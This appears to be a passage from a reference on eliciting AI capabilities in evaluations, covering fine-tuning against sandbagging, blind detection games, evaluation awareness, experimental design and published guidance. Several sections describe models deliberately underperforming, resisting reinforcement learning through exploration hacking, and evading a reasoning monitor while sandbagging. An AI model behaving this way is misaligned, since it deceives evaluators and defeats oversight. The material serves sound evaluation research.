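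On code and mathematics, fine-tuning on a handful of good solutions recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Fine-tuning on solutions written by a weaker model often left the score well short of the target, no matter how many were used.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that need fewer resources. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the earlier study used password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, whose training also disrupts their internal processing. Both prompting and fine-tuning could recover the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could on code generation. Activation steering,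 which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal signals while it runs, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

Le and colleagues then showed that another form of steering can work. They set a few internal signals to the values those signals have when the same model answers honestly, rather than adding a push. On eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores on multiple-choice questions. For example, a model that scored 25% locked and 90% unlocked would reach at least 86%. On the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99% and 94% of the gap for two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. It also worked on code for three programming models, though not reliably for a general one, and it couldn't restore coherent answers from a circuit-broken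 model.

The method needs only two to five pairs of honest and underperforming answers from the model, but an evaluator with an unfamiliar model may have no honest answers to start from.

In a model that Le and colleagues examined closely, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the signal was about 60% of the way to its honest value, and then rose sharply. Any elicitation method that is slightly too weak may therefore produce no gain. Five failed attempts to raise a score are weaker evidence of inability than they appear, because an attempt that nearly worked looks the same as one that was far from working.

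### When evaluators don't know which model is hiding something

In those experiments the researchers knew there was a skill to find. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a blind test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. A second team had to work out which two, and on which tests.

The second team, working without fine-tuning, spent 160 person-hours and judged one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the underperformers and wrongly flagged all three honest models. The team relied mostly on prompting, with worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses. It reasoned that a model that was holding back would improve unusually much under some prompt. But the honest models improved too, each with different prompts, and one of the underperformers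 improved less than some of the honest models. Reading trajectories also misled the team. One honest model looked suspicious because it kept repeating commands that had already failed, which weak models often do.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. For each test, it trained the model on a single worked solution written by a stronger model. This exposed the underperforming model that the team had missed. The other underperforming model held back only on a set of hacking challenges that required tools, and the team had no time to set up training for those. When the researchers did so after the game, the model's score rose by 35 percentage points. Still, only two of the team's five final judgements were correct, partly because one model that wasn't holding back had gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond and so still appeared to be underperforming.

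This result is more encouraging for a capability evaluation than the tally suggests, because the evaluator wants to know what the model can do and doesn't have to decide whether an earlier low score was deliberate. Training on one solution to the same kind of task restored the full hidden performance of both underperforming models. Training on a different kind of task worked for the model that held back on many tests, but not for the one that held back only on the hacking challenges. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't raise either model's score.

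Fine-tuning can also add new skill as well as recover hidden skill, and in the same experiment the two were hard to separate. The second underperformer gained 35 points from training but only 13 from its password. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same moves and the model could replay the winning sequence. The team also trained for many passes and kept the version that scored highest on the evaluation itself, not on a tuning set, which inflates every gain a little.

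Both underperforming models came from one base model, Llama-3.3-70B. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models that hold back for their own reasons may be harder to elicit than password-locked models.

### The argument that fine-tuning bounds capability

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the reasoning by which a developer could go from a low score after fine-tuning to a limit on what the model can do. In simplified form:

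1. If the model would hold back on the test items, it also holds back on the training items.
2. Holding back earns a worse score in training.
3. Training removes behaviour that earns a worse score, and the change carries over to similar test items.
4. The score after training is therefore at least close to what the model could do in use.

The third step is plausible because "do badly on this test" is a simple habit, and training can remove such habits with few examples. The one-solution results are consistent with this. The other steps depend on the training data, the scoring, and what the model tries.

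The training data have to cover whatever the model might hold back on. Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back on just one of them, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test half and so is never trained on. A random split is much less reassuring with ten different tasks than with many similar ones. The underperformer that held back only on hacking challenges is a real example of this problem. Training on the tested task itself avoids the problem, but may teach the model the skill instead of revealing that it already had it.

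The data also have to be good enough. If people write the solutions, the model learns to work as well as those people do, and a model that could do better may not show it. Copying a human approach may also make the model perform worse. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so a human solution might be a poor guide for them. Redwood Research replies that demonstrations should stay useful until models are far beyond human ability, because people can spend a week preparing an action that an agent produces in five minutes. This argument is weaker in fields such as mathematics, where AI has proved results that people could not.

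Reinforcement learning doesn't require demonstrations, but it does require a score that reliably separates good work from bad. Hidden tests can provide that score for a program, but someone grading a research plan may not be able to tell a model's best effort from weaker work that looks competent. If the two get the same score, training won't correct the weaker work.

Reinforcement learning also needs the model to succeed sometimes, because it can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. Suppose an evaluator trains on 1,000 items with 16 attempts at each. If the model succeeds in 1% of attempts, about 150 items will have at least one success. If it succeeds in 0.001%, all 16,000 attempts will probably fail, and the score will stay flat whether or not the model has the skill. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models trained to avoid successful behaviour can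 resist reinforcement learning in this way, while supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly recovered the skill.

Defenders of the argument respond that a person can suggest a promising strategy, check that the model carries it out properly, and write substitute actions if it doesn't. This works when somebody knows what a good strategy looks like. Redwood Research itself treats how well elicitation works as an empirical question, and recommends testing each procedure on models with known hidden skills. Such tests can only confirm that a procedure recovers skills the researchers already know how to bring out.

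The argument seems strong enough to rely on for tasks that have many similar items, good solutions to train on and automatic marking. For long, open-ended work that nobody can demonstrate or mark well, a low score after fine-tuning shows only that another attempt at elicitation failed, although fine-tuning is a more thorough attempt than trying another prompt.

### Fine-tuning in practice

OpenAI used fine-tuning as an elicitation condition before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Anyone who downloads the weights can train them further, so OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) holds that a rigorous assessment should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise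 and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from training with a web browser, so the gain doesn't mean the model had been hiding this much knowledge.

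In cybersecurity, training barely helped. Wallace and colleagues trained on 264 hacking challenges, used Cybench to decide when to stop, and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. The score on that test rose only within the margin of error. In simulated networks, the model solved nothing without hints, before or after training. Supervised fine-tuning and two ways of picking the best of several attempts added at most four points.

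The lack of improvement is informative, because this model never refused the cybersecurity tasks and had plenty of attempts to learn from, but it is not conclusive. Many of the remaining failures were general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach, and a better scaffold might have prevented some of them. Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the model's capability, partly because their scaffolds were simple and their training sets small. Fine-tuning therefore adds to the work on tools and budgets but can't replace it.

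### What awareness of a test does to a score

Current models often recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked twelve models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use, and the leading models scored well above chance. A model's answer can depend heavily on what the question asks about. For the same transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 gave a probability of at most 0.05 when asked about the task's motivation and more than 0.89 when asked about the transcript's origin. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six measures of awareness across 37 models and found a significant correlation in only one of the fifteen pairs. A single "awareness rate" is hard to interpret if the report doesn't say how it was measured.

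Counting how often a model mentions being tested underestimates how often it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Asking the model afterwards can overestimate awareness. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, the answer doesn't show whether the model had recognised the test while it was working.

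Recognising a test doesn't by itself lower a model's capability score, and the model might try harder. The clearest effects so far are in alignment evaluations, which test what a model tends to do. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of such evaluations. When researchers directly strengthened or weakened this awareness, behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. According to the newsletter Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than its predecessor that it was being evaluated, and Apollo Research concluded that this made its tests of the model considerably less useful.

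Redwood Research argued in its essay that the models of the time were not capable enough to underperform selectively, so prompting a version without refusals would be enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) weakens that argument. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform in evaluations without being caught by a monitor that read its reasoning. OpenAI stresses that these findings rest largely on tests where it instructed the model to evade monitoring. They don't show that the model underperforms unprompted, but evaluators can no longer treat the absence of suspicious reasoning as good evidence that a model is not underperforming.

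An evaluator can treat signs of a test as part of the elicitation condition and measure their effect on the score. This means running some items in their usual form and again with realistic file names, a plausible purpose and no mention of scoring. If the model solves 40% of the usual items and 55% of the realistic ones, over enough trials to rule out chance, the usual form under-elicits it. Comparing trials in which the model mentions a test with trials in which it doesn't is less reliable, because artificial-looking items may also be harder. The report should give both scores, the share of trajectories that mention a test and, if the evaluator asked the model afterwards whether it had recognised one, the exact question. Equal scores are only weak evidence that recognising a test has no effect, since the model may have recognised both versions.

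### When fine-tuning has to be among the conditions

| Claim | Is fine-tuning needed? |
|---|---|
| The model can do the task | No, if it has already succeeded |
| Users of a product typically get this score | No, because training would make it a different product |
| People with these resources could not do the task with the open weights | Yes, up to the amount of training those people could afford |
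| A model that only its developer can train lacks a dangerous skill | Yes, unless there is separate evidence that it isn't holding back |

In the last case, the fine-tuned score may exceed anything that users could reach, which errs on the safe side. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, think a claim of adequate elicitation may be defensible for human misuse when evaluators have more access than the public, such as fine-tuning and a version without safety training. They see no current way to justify such a claim for a model acting on its own.

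Outside evaluators often can't fine-tune a model, but they may get other access that helps. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. An evaluator can also ask the developer to do the training. The evaluator then gives the developer solutions for the tuning set and keeps the evaluation set private.

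Some checks for deliberate underperformance need only the model's answers. On 100 four-option questions, guessing gives about 25 correct answers on average, and it would produce a score of 12 or lower only about once in 1,000 attempts. A model that scores this low probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. A normal score doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance, though. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so this check would miss them. Another warning sign is a model that fails easy items while solving harder ones of the same kind, or scores well below the trend of its predecessors.

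Without fine-tuning, a valid success still counts in full, but a failure supports only a narrow claim. For example, the evaluator can say that the model solved none of 60 tasks in two scaffolds with 50 million tokens per trial, and that people limited to the same access and similar methods probably couldn't get it to solve them either. To conclude that the model lacks the skill, the evaluator has to assume that the model wasn't holding back, and should state that assumption next to the score.

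## Planning the whole set of conditions on a fixed budget

An evaluator who varies scaffolds, prompts, token budgets, reasoning effort and submission rules soon has more combinations than they can afford to run. For example, testing every combination of 3 scaffolds, 2 prompts, 2 effort levels, 4 token budgets and 3 ways of scoring repeated submissions on a hypothetical 100-item benchmark gives 144 conditions. Five trials of every item in each condition would require 72,000 trials.

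Most of those conditions don't need trials of their own. One set of long trials covers all four token budgets and, if the evaluator saves every submission, all three ways of scoring. Only scaffold, prompt and effort need separate trials, which leaves 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 conditions to run.

### Testing every combination

Full crossing runs all 12 conditions. With five trials on each of 100 items, that takes 12 × 100 × 5 = 6,000 trials. If half are medium-effort trials at $3 each and half are high-effort trials at $8 each, the total cost is $33,000.

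The advantage of full crossing is that it shows every interaction. Two choices interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose the three scaffolds are a simple loop, a loop that summarises long histories, and a loop with a rater that reviews answers. With a plain prompt, the model's true success rates are:

| Scaffold | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 46% | 46% |
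| Summarising loop | 46% | 62% |
| Loop with a rater | 50% | 51% |

The other prompt tells the model to test its work, and adds 2 points in every condition. At medium effort, trials rarely exceed the context window, so summarising makes no difference. At high effort, the model reasons better but writes much more, and the simple loop loses as many trials to overflow as it gains from the better reasoning. The summarising loop keeps the full gain at high effort, and reaches 64% with the testing prompt.

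Full crossing also makes good use of each trial. Half of the 6,000 trials are at each effort level, so the estimate of effort's average effect compares 3,000 trials with another 3,000. But each additional two-way choice doubles the number of conditions, and so doubles the trials needed to keep the same number in each condition.

### Changing one thing at a time

Testing each alternative separately against a baseline takes fewer trials, here 2,500 across 5 conditions. The baseline is the simple loop with the plain prompt at medium effort, and it scores 46%. Switching to the summarising loop or to high effort leaves the score at 46%, while the testing prompt raises it to 48% and the rater to 50%. The evaluator combines the two changes that helped, gets 52%, and concludes that summarising and effort don't matter. But the best condition scores 12 points higher, and it needs both the summarising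 loop and high effort, which made no difference separately.

In an adaptive version, the evaluator keeps each improvement before trying the next change. The evaluator moves to the rater (50%), adds the testing prompt (52%) and then high effort (53%), and so also misses the summarising loop. If the evaluator had started from high effort, the summarising loop would have scored 62% at the first attempt. Starting from the settings that seem likely to be strongest therefore makes sense, even if they cost more.

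Splitting a large experiment into several small ones carries a similar risk. Cook (2022), in *interaction effects*, describes testing five factors, keeping the one that mattered, and then testing it with four new ones. This approach assumes that the discarded factors don't interact with the new ones. Cook considers that assumption an educated guess, but still thinks the approach is better than testing every factor separately.

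### Testing part of the grid

Partial crossing runs a balanced selection of the combinations. Half of the 12 conditions would take 3,000 trials. The danger is easiest to see with only the simple and summarising loops, which leaves eight conditions. One balanced half is:

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Simple loop, plain prompt, high effort | 46% |
| Simple loop, testing prompt, medium effort | 48% |
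| Summarising loop, plain prompt, medium effort | 46% |
| Summarising loop, testing prompt, high effort | 64% |

The testing prompt's true effect is 2 points, but it appears to be 10 in these four conditions, where the testing prompt averages 56% and the plain prompt 46%. The other 8 points come from the interaction between scaffold and effort, which we can't separate from the prompt's effect using only these conditions. In the other four conditions, the same calculation would make the testing prompt look 6 points worse than the plain one.

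The mixing does less harm when there are more factors. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested 16 of the 32 combinations of five changes to the training of small language models. In that design, the effect of a single change mixes only with a four-way interaction, and the effect of a pair only with a three-way one. Large three-way and four-way interactions are probably rarer than large two-way ones, so partial crossing becomes attractive from about five factors. With three factors, it saves little and can give misleading results.

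If the aim is a high score and not an explanation, the adaptive one-at-a-time plan can do better than partial crossing. *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* compared the two in simulations based on 27 published full crossings from science and engineering. The adaptive plan did better when random error was below about a quarter of the factor effects, or when interactions were large. Random error is rarely that small in capability evaluations. With one trial on each of 70 items, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of at least 5 points, so an effect would have to exceed about 20 points for the error to be small enough.

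### How large interactions are in practice

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) is one of the few studies to test every combination of a set of scaffold parts. The five parts were planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, each either on or off, which gives 32 combinations. Llama-3.1-8B, an older small model, answered 100 HotpotQA questions under each combination. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely an answer's words match the reference.

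Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217. Adding it to planning, tool use and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. A one-at-a-time search would fail if effects reversed like this, but these figures come from a single run. Over ten runs, the tool-use score of 0.284 fell to 0.233 and the four-component score of 0.254 fell to 0.170, so much of the reversal was probably chance.

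Adding parts one at a time would have found the best combination on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although Liu concludes that this approach would stall at tool use. In Liu's study, tool use alone solved 22% of the problems, adding reflection raised this to 33%, and adding structured reasoning to those two raised it to 43%, the best result of all.

Adding five separate effects together explained 91.6% of the variation in scores across the 32 HotpotQA conditions, and predicted left-out conditions better than a model with an interaction for every pair. But most of that fit comes from the tools, whose instructions also included directions for submitting an answer. Conditions with tools averaged 0.204, and those without averaged 0.043. The fit is therefore little help in choosing the best condition with tools.

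Evidence from agents is mixed too. In a test on 15 customer-service tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found that a scaffold with worked examples tied for best with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but was second worst with Claude Haiku 4.5. The difference is a lead of three tasks instead of one, which chance could easily produce. In pooled results from several agent benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found that the interaction between model and scaffold stayed small whichever benchmark and scaffold they left out. Interactions are therefore common enough that an evaluator should test the likely ones, such as effort with context handling, but they don't justify testing every combination.

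The scaffold is usually the first thing to vary. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, changing the scaffold around one model added 11.0 points, while changing the model inside a scaffold added 5.1 to 6.0 points.

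### Screening first, then confirming

Screening tests every condition cheaply and spends the repeats on the best few:

1. Run each of the 12 conditions once on the 70 tuning items, which takes 840 trials.
2. Read trajectories from the weakest conditions, in case a crash or a cut-off instruction explains the score.
3. Choose two conditions and freeze them.
4. Run both five times on the other 30 items, which takes 300 trials.

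The total is 1,140 trials, about a fifth of full crossing. With both finalists at high effort, it costs $7,020 instead of $33,000.

| Design | Conditions | Trials | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full crossing | 12 | 6,000 | Small differences between conditions |
| Half of the grid | 6 | 3,000 | Which choice caused a gain |
| One change at a time | 5 | 2,500 | Gains that need two changes together |
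| Screening, then confirmation | 12, then 2 | 1,140 | Small and moderate differences |

In the invented example, at least one version of the summarising loop at high effort would almost always reach the final, because it is so far ahead. But a condition only 3 points better than eleven equal ones would finish in the top two only about 40% of the time. The evaluator should therefore look at averages across conditions as well as at single conditions. The screening round has 420 trials at each effort level, so chance moves the average effect of effort by only about 2 points.

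The evaluator can also screen in several rounds. Running all 12 conditions on 30 items and only the best four on the other 40 takes 520 trials instead of 840. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the general method, successive halving. In its example, 81 candidates start with a small budget, and each round keeps the best third and triples their budget. The whole search uses about as much budget as 12 full runs, instead of 81. The items need to be in random order, because otherwise a scaffold that helps only on long tasks would drop out in a round of short ones.

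More elaborate methods choose which condition to test next after every batch. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) accounts for each configuration's price and can recommend one that has been run on only part of the benchmark. Such methods save the most when conditions differ widely in price. They are less useful for explaining why one condition did best, because the weak ones get few trials.

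### The price of a small final set

Screening leaves only 30 items for the reported score. If the mean success rate is 0.5 and success rates vary across items with a variance of 0.15, the earlier variance formula gives

√(0.10/150 + 0.15/30) = 0.075, or 7.5 points

Full crossing on all 100 items would give 4.1 points. The 30 items are also too few to separate finalists that are less than roughly 9 points apart.

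An evaluator who expects a few large differences between conditions can reverse the split. Screening on 30 items and confirming on 70 takes 1,060 trials and lowers the standard error to 4.9 points. The screening round is noisier, though, so this is a bad plan for finding a condition only a few points better than the rest.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

As in a search for the best prompt, the winner's score in the screening round is partly luck, so the final score has to come from new items. If all 12 conditions were equally good and each had one trial on each of 70 items, each score would have a standard error of √(0.10/70), or 3.8 points. The highest of 12 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.63 standard errors above the mean, so the best condition would look 1.63 × 3.8 = 6.2 points better than the average of the 12 by luck alone.

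The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives multipliers of 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. The inflation also shrinks slowly as items are added. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that halving it takes about four times as many items.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect on 14 leaderboards. They ranked the entries on a random half of the tasks and scored the winner again on the other half. On average, the winner's first score was about 2.4 points too high. They estimate that the leaders' scores on SWE-bench Verified are 0.9 points too high. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

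The bias is worse when a search repeatedly uses the same few items. Hu and Tang studied loops in which a small model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better. When the loop used 16 items to compare rewrites, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points above. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

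Fresh items don't remove all selection bias. If the evaluator confirms two equally good finalists on the 30 items and reports the higher score, that score will be about 1.5 points too high. The evaluator can avoid this by naming the main condition before the confirmation round or by reporting both scores.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the items many times instead of once, each time choosing a condition on one part and scoring it on the other, and averages the results. In the invented example, the evaluator could run all 12 conditions once on all 100 items, which takes 1,200 trials, and do the splitting afterwards. The standard error would be about 5 points instead of 7.5. The result describes the procedure of picking from these 12 conditions, not any one of them. It is valid only if the evaluator fixed the conditions beforehand, because rewriting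 a prompt to fix failures on these items leaves no fresh items to split.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and law questions with eleven open models. The best prompt's score on the items used to select it was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference. Part of that gap arises because the reference is a weighted average over the shortlisted prompts, not the best prompt's own score.

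### When to stop adding conditions

The evaluator should write down a stopping rule before seeing any scores. Under the AI Security Institute's protocol for elicitation experiments, researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also report failed attempts, so readers can see how much searching produced the best score.

METR (2024) sets a minimum for the first condition. The model needs step-by-step reasoning, a command line whose output it can read, and some way to handle tasks longer than its context. For an agent task, stopping below that minimum is hard to justify, even if scores seem to have stopped improving.

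The simplest rule for when to stop adding conditions is to set a minimum gain in advance. For example, the evaluator might stop when three substantially different new conditions in a row have each failed to add 6 points. The right minimum depends on the amount of data. With 70 items and five trials each, the difference between two conditions typically has a standard error of about 3 points, so a true gain of almost 6 points is still plausible when the observed gain is zero. Waiting until the best score stops rising doesn't work, because the best score tends to rise by chance as conditions are added. With one trial per item, the best of 24 equally good conditions will look about 1.2 points better than the best of 12.

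Besides the scores, this decision requires that the curve of score against token budget be flat according to the plateau test, and that the remaining failures look real to someone who reads the trajectories. If trials keep running out of memory, the evaluator has more work to do, even after ten conditions with equal scores.

An independent team can then try to improve the result, using the same tuning items and a fixed budget, without seeing what the original team tried. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 40% chance that an easy improvement exists, and that the independent team would find it half the time if it does. If the team finds nothing, the chance falls to 25%. A second independent team would lower it less than this arithmetic suggests, because people who have read the same papers tend to have the same ideas.

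*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses software to stop repeating trials once the estimate is precise enough. When the success rate appears to be below 1%, the software multiplies the width of the uncertainty interval by five, so that testing continues long enough to catch rare successes. This protects against stopping too early within a condition, but it can't show that the model needs a different scaffold.

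Evaluators can't decide when to stop adding conditions from a list of methods alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer's policy 50% on elicitation. The policy listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, but didn't show that these methods matched what likely attackers would do.

### Conditions nobody thought of

Suppose a model fails under all 12 conditions. If an evaluator had drawn them at random from every condition that could ever exist, the result would suggest, at 95% confidence, that at most 22% of all possible conditions work. Even that wouldn't be very reassuring, since an attacker needs only one. And the 12 aren't a random sample. They are the ones that a few people could think of and build in a few weeks, so they couldn't include next year's scaffold. A confidence interval covers variation in the items, trials or wordings that an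 evaluator has sampled, but it doesn't cover methods that don't exist yet.

A safety margin can partly substitute for running more conditions. If a developer plans to add safeguards once a model solves 50% of a set of attack tasks, a 15-point margin means adding them at 35%. The evaluator can choose the margin by recording how much other people later improved the scores of earlier models. If the largest improvement was 12 points, a 15-point margin would cover another of that size.

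Such a margin covers ordinary progress in prompts and scaffolds and some sampling error. It fails when a new method works far better than earlier ones. GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows rose from 5% to 71% with one new scaffold, and no sensible margin would have covered that. A margin in percentage points is especially unreliable for scores near zero, because a model at 0% may lack only one tool.

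The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. Evaluators could therefore add another kind of margin by planning as if the model had been trained with up to 20 times the compute. This requires a reliable forecast of how the score rises with compute, which evaluators often don't have for dangerous skills.

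Easier tasks give a more useful warning. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing both at the dangerous level and within a margin below it. A model that fails a complete network attack but carries out most of its stages may need only a better scaffold to succeed, while a model that fails every stage probably needs more than that. The paper also recommends that experts agree on the threshold while designing the evaluation, before they see the results. The same should apply to the margin, since a developer with a launch date has a reason to shrink it. The margin also needs an expiry date, after which someone repeats the test with newer methods.

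### Minimum designs for the five claims

The designs below are this reference's own judgement, not a published standard. They are for an evaluator who has already repaired the first condition and read its trajectories. Each is a minimum, and a claim with serious consequences needs more.

In the table, a comparison between models includes a shared condition and an equal search for each model, and the report gives both results. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) treats only the shared scaffold as a test of the models themselves.

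| Claim | Conditions | Items and trials | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do this | One that works | At least two successes in five trials of the item, with both trajectories read | One condition is enough for existence, and a second success makes a fluke unlikely |
| People with stated resources cannot get the model to do this | At least two different scaffolds, two prompts aimed at observed failures, and the two highest effort levels, screened together; the largest budget those people could afford; fine-tuning if they could do it; an attempt by an independent team | At least 59 failed trials on each of the items closest to success, under the strongest condition | Failures under one condition say little about others, and 59 failures rule out success rates above 5% only for the condition tested |
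| The model typically scores X | The scaffold, budget and effort that users have, with about five wordings spread over the items | As many items as possible, with one trial each | Differences between items usually cause most of the error, and a single wording may be unusual |
| The model beats another model | One shared condition, plus an equal search for each model; a second shared scaffold if the scores are close | The same items for both, with enough repeats to detect the smallest difference that matters | The order may depend on the scaffold, and pairing the items removes much of the noise |
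| The model does this dependably | The exact system that will go into use, with the harmless changes it will meet there | At least 59 trials of each critical task; for a success rate above 95%, all must succeed | Five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate of 55% |

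## Judging a reported result by the published standards

Most people who rely on a capability score didn't run the test, so they have to judge from the report whether the test conditions were good enough to support the claim. They can compare the report with guidance that several organisations have published on what evaluators should do and disclose. This guidance is fairly clear about disclosure, but it includes little on how many trials, prompts or scaffolds are enough.

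### What the guidance asks for

The main US document is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST released it as a draft in January 2026 and asked for comments by 31 March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to that draft. In November, NIST opened another draft for comment until 22 February (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). It covers uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's ability to do a task.

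The UK AI Security Institute announced the July guide, the network's first best-practice document, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, published *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. It describes common practice among the Forum's members and doesn't set rules.

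| Topic | NIST draft | International Network | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | A setting that trades cost against uncertainty | Several per item, as the budget allows | Several runs |
| Prompts | Check how sensitive the score is to them | Improve them on separate items and record each change | Vary the wording |
| Scaffolds | Covered, since the draft includes agents | Mostly left to other documents | Match what likely attackers could use |
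| Budget and effort | Control costs | Report the reasoning effort | Match likely attackers' resources |
| Disclosure | Settings, qualified claims and, where possible, transcripts | All settings, model version, provider and uncertainty | Possibly the reasons for thresholds, and margins of error |

The clearest numbers are the International Network's percentages for dividing items into exploratory, tuning and evaluation sets. The Network tells evaluators to balance the number of trials against their budget and document the choice. It recommends choosing the number of items with a power analysis, which calculates how many are needed to detect a difference of a given size. The Forum's chapters on benchmarks and on "bottleneck" skills, which experts think novices would need to acquire to cause serious harm, call for varied prompts and repeated runs but don't specify how many.

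The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI law, sets quality standards for evaluations in Appendix 3 of its safety chapter. As the International Network summarises it, the appendix requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the score reflects the model and not a fault in the test. External validity means the result carries over to real conditions, and reproducibility means someone else could repeat the test and get a similar result. These standards don't by themselves specify how many trials to run.

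No single number of trials would suit every claim, but an evaluator can follow advice to run "multiple trials" and still learn very little. Two trials count as multiple, and two failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. A more useful rule would require evaluators to report the highest success rate that is still plausible given their failures, so that readers could see how weak the evidence was regardless of the number of trials.

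The guidance is also thinnest for agents, where the choice of conditions matters most. The International Network puts agent tests outside its scope, although it says many of its practices apply to them. For scaffold design, it refers evaluators to the NIST draft and METR's 2024 protocol, among others. It also leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, and which practices evaluators should put first when they can't afford all of them.

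On disclosure, the guide is much more specific. It tells evaluators to record:

- the model version, the provider and the exact version of the evaluation code
- the prompt templates, sampling settings and reasoning effort
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them
- which settings they tried and discarded, and why
- how they combined several trials into one score
- any trajectories in which the model mentioned being tested

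It also asks them to keep the full logs, including those of any language model that marked the answers. The list of discarded settings is especially useful because it helps readers judge how much of a high score may be luck.

### Should repeated runs be a requirement?

In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University argue that the draft asks for too little. They think running each task several times should be a basic requirement rather than an optional setting, and they run each task five times in their own work. They also want evaluators to vary the conditions deliberately by rewording instructions, changing the data format, and simulating failures such as a tool timing out.

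The main argument is that two very different agents can have the same average score. Suppose agent A always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks, and agent B has a 70% chance of solving each one. Both score about 70% in a single run. A company could keep A away from the 30 tasks it fails, but it can't predict which tasks B will fail next time. A second run would reveal the difference, since none of A's results would change and about 42 of B's would. Five runs give more information about each task, although B would still pass about 17 tasks all five times by luck.

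The case for varied conditions rests on a Princeton University team's tests of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Agents often handled real technical failures well, yet did worse when someone rephrased the request without changing its meaning. A test that uses one wording can't detect this. The NIST draft acknowledges that prompt format and the test environment can shift results in ways the usual statistics don't capture. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to measure and report those shifts.

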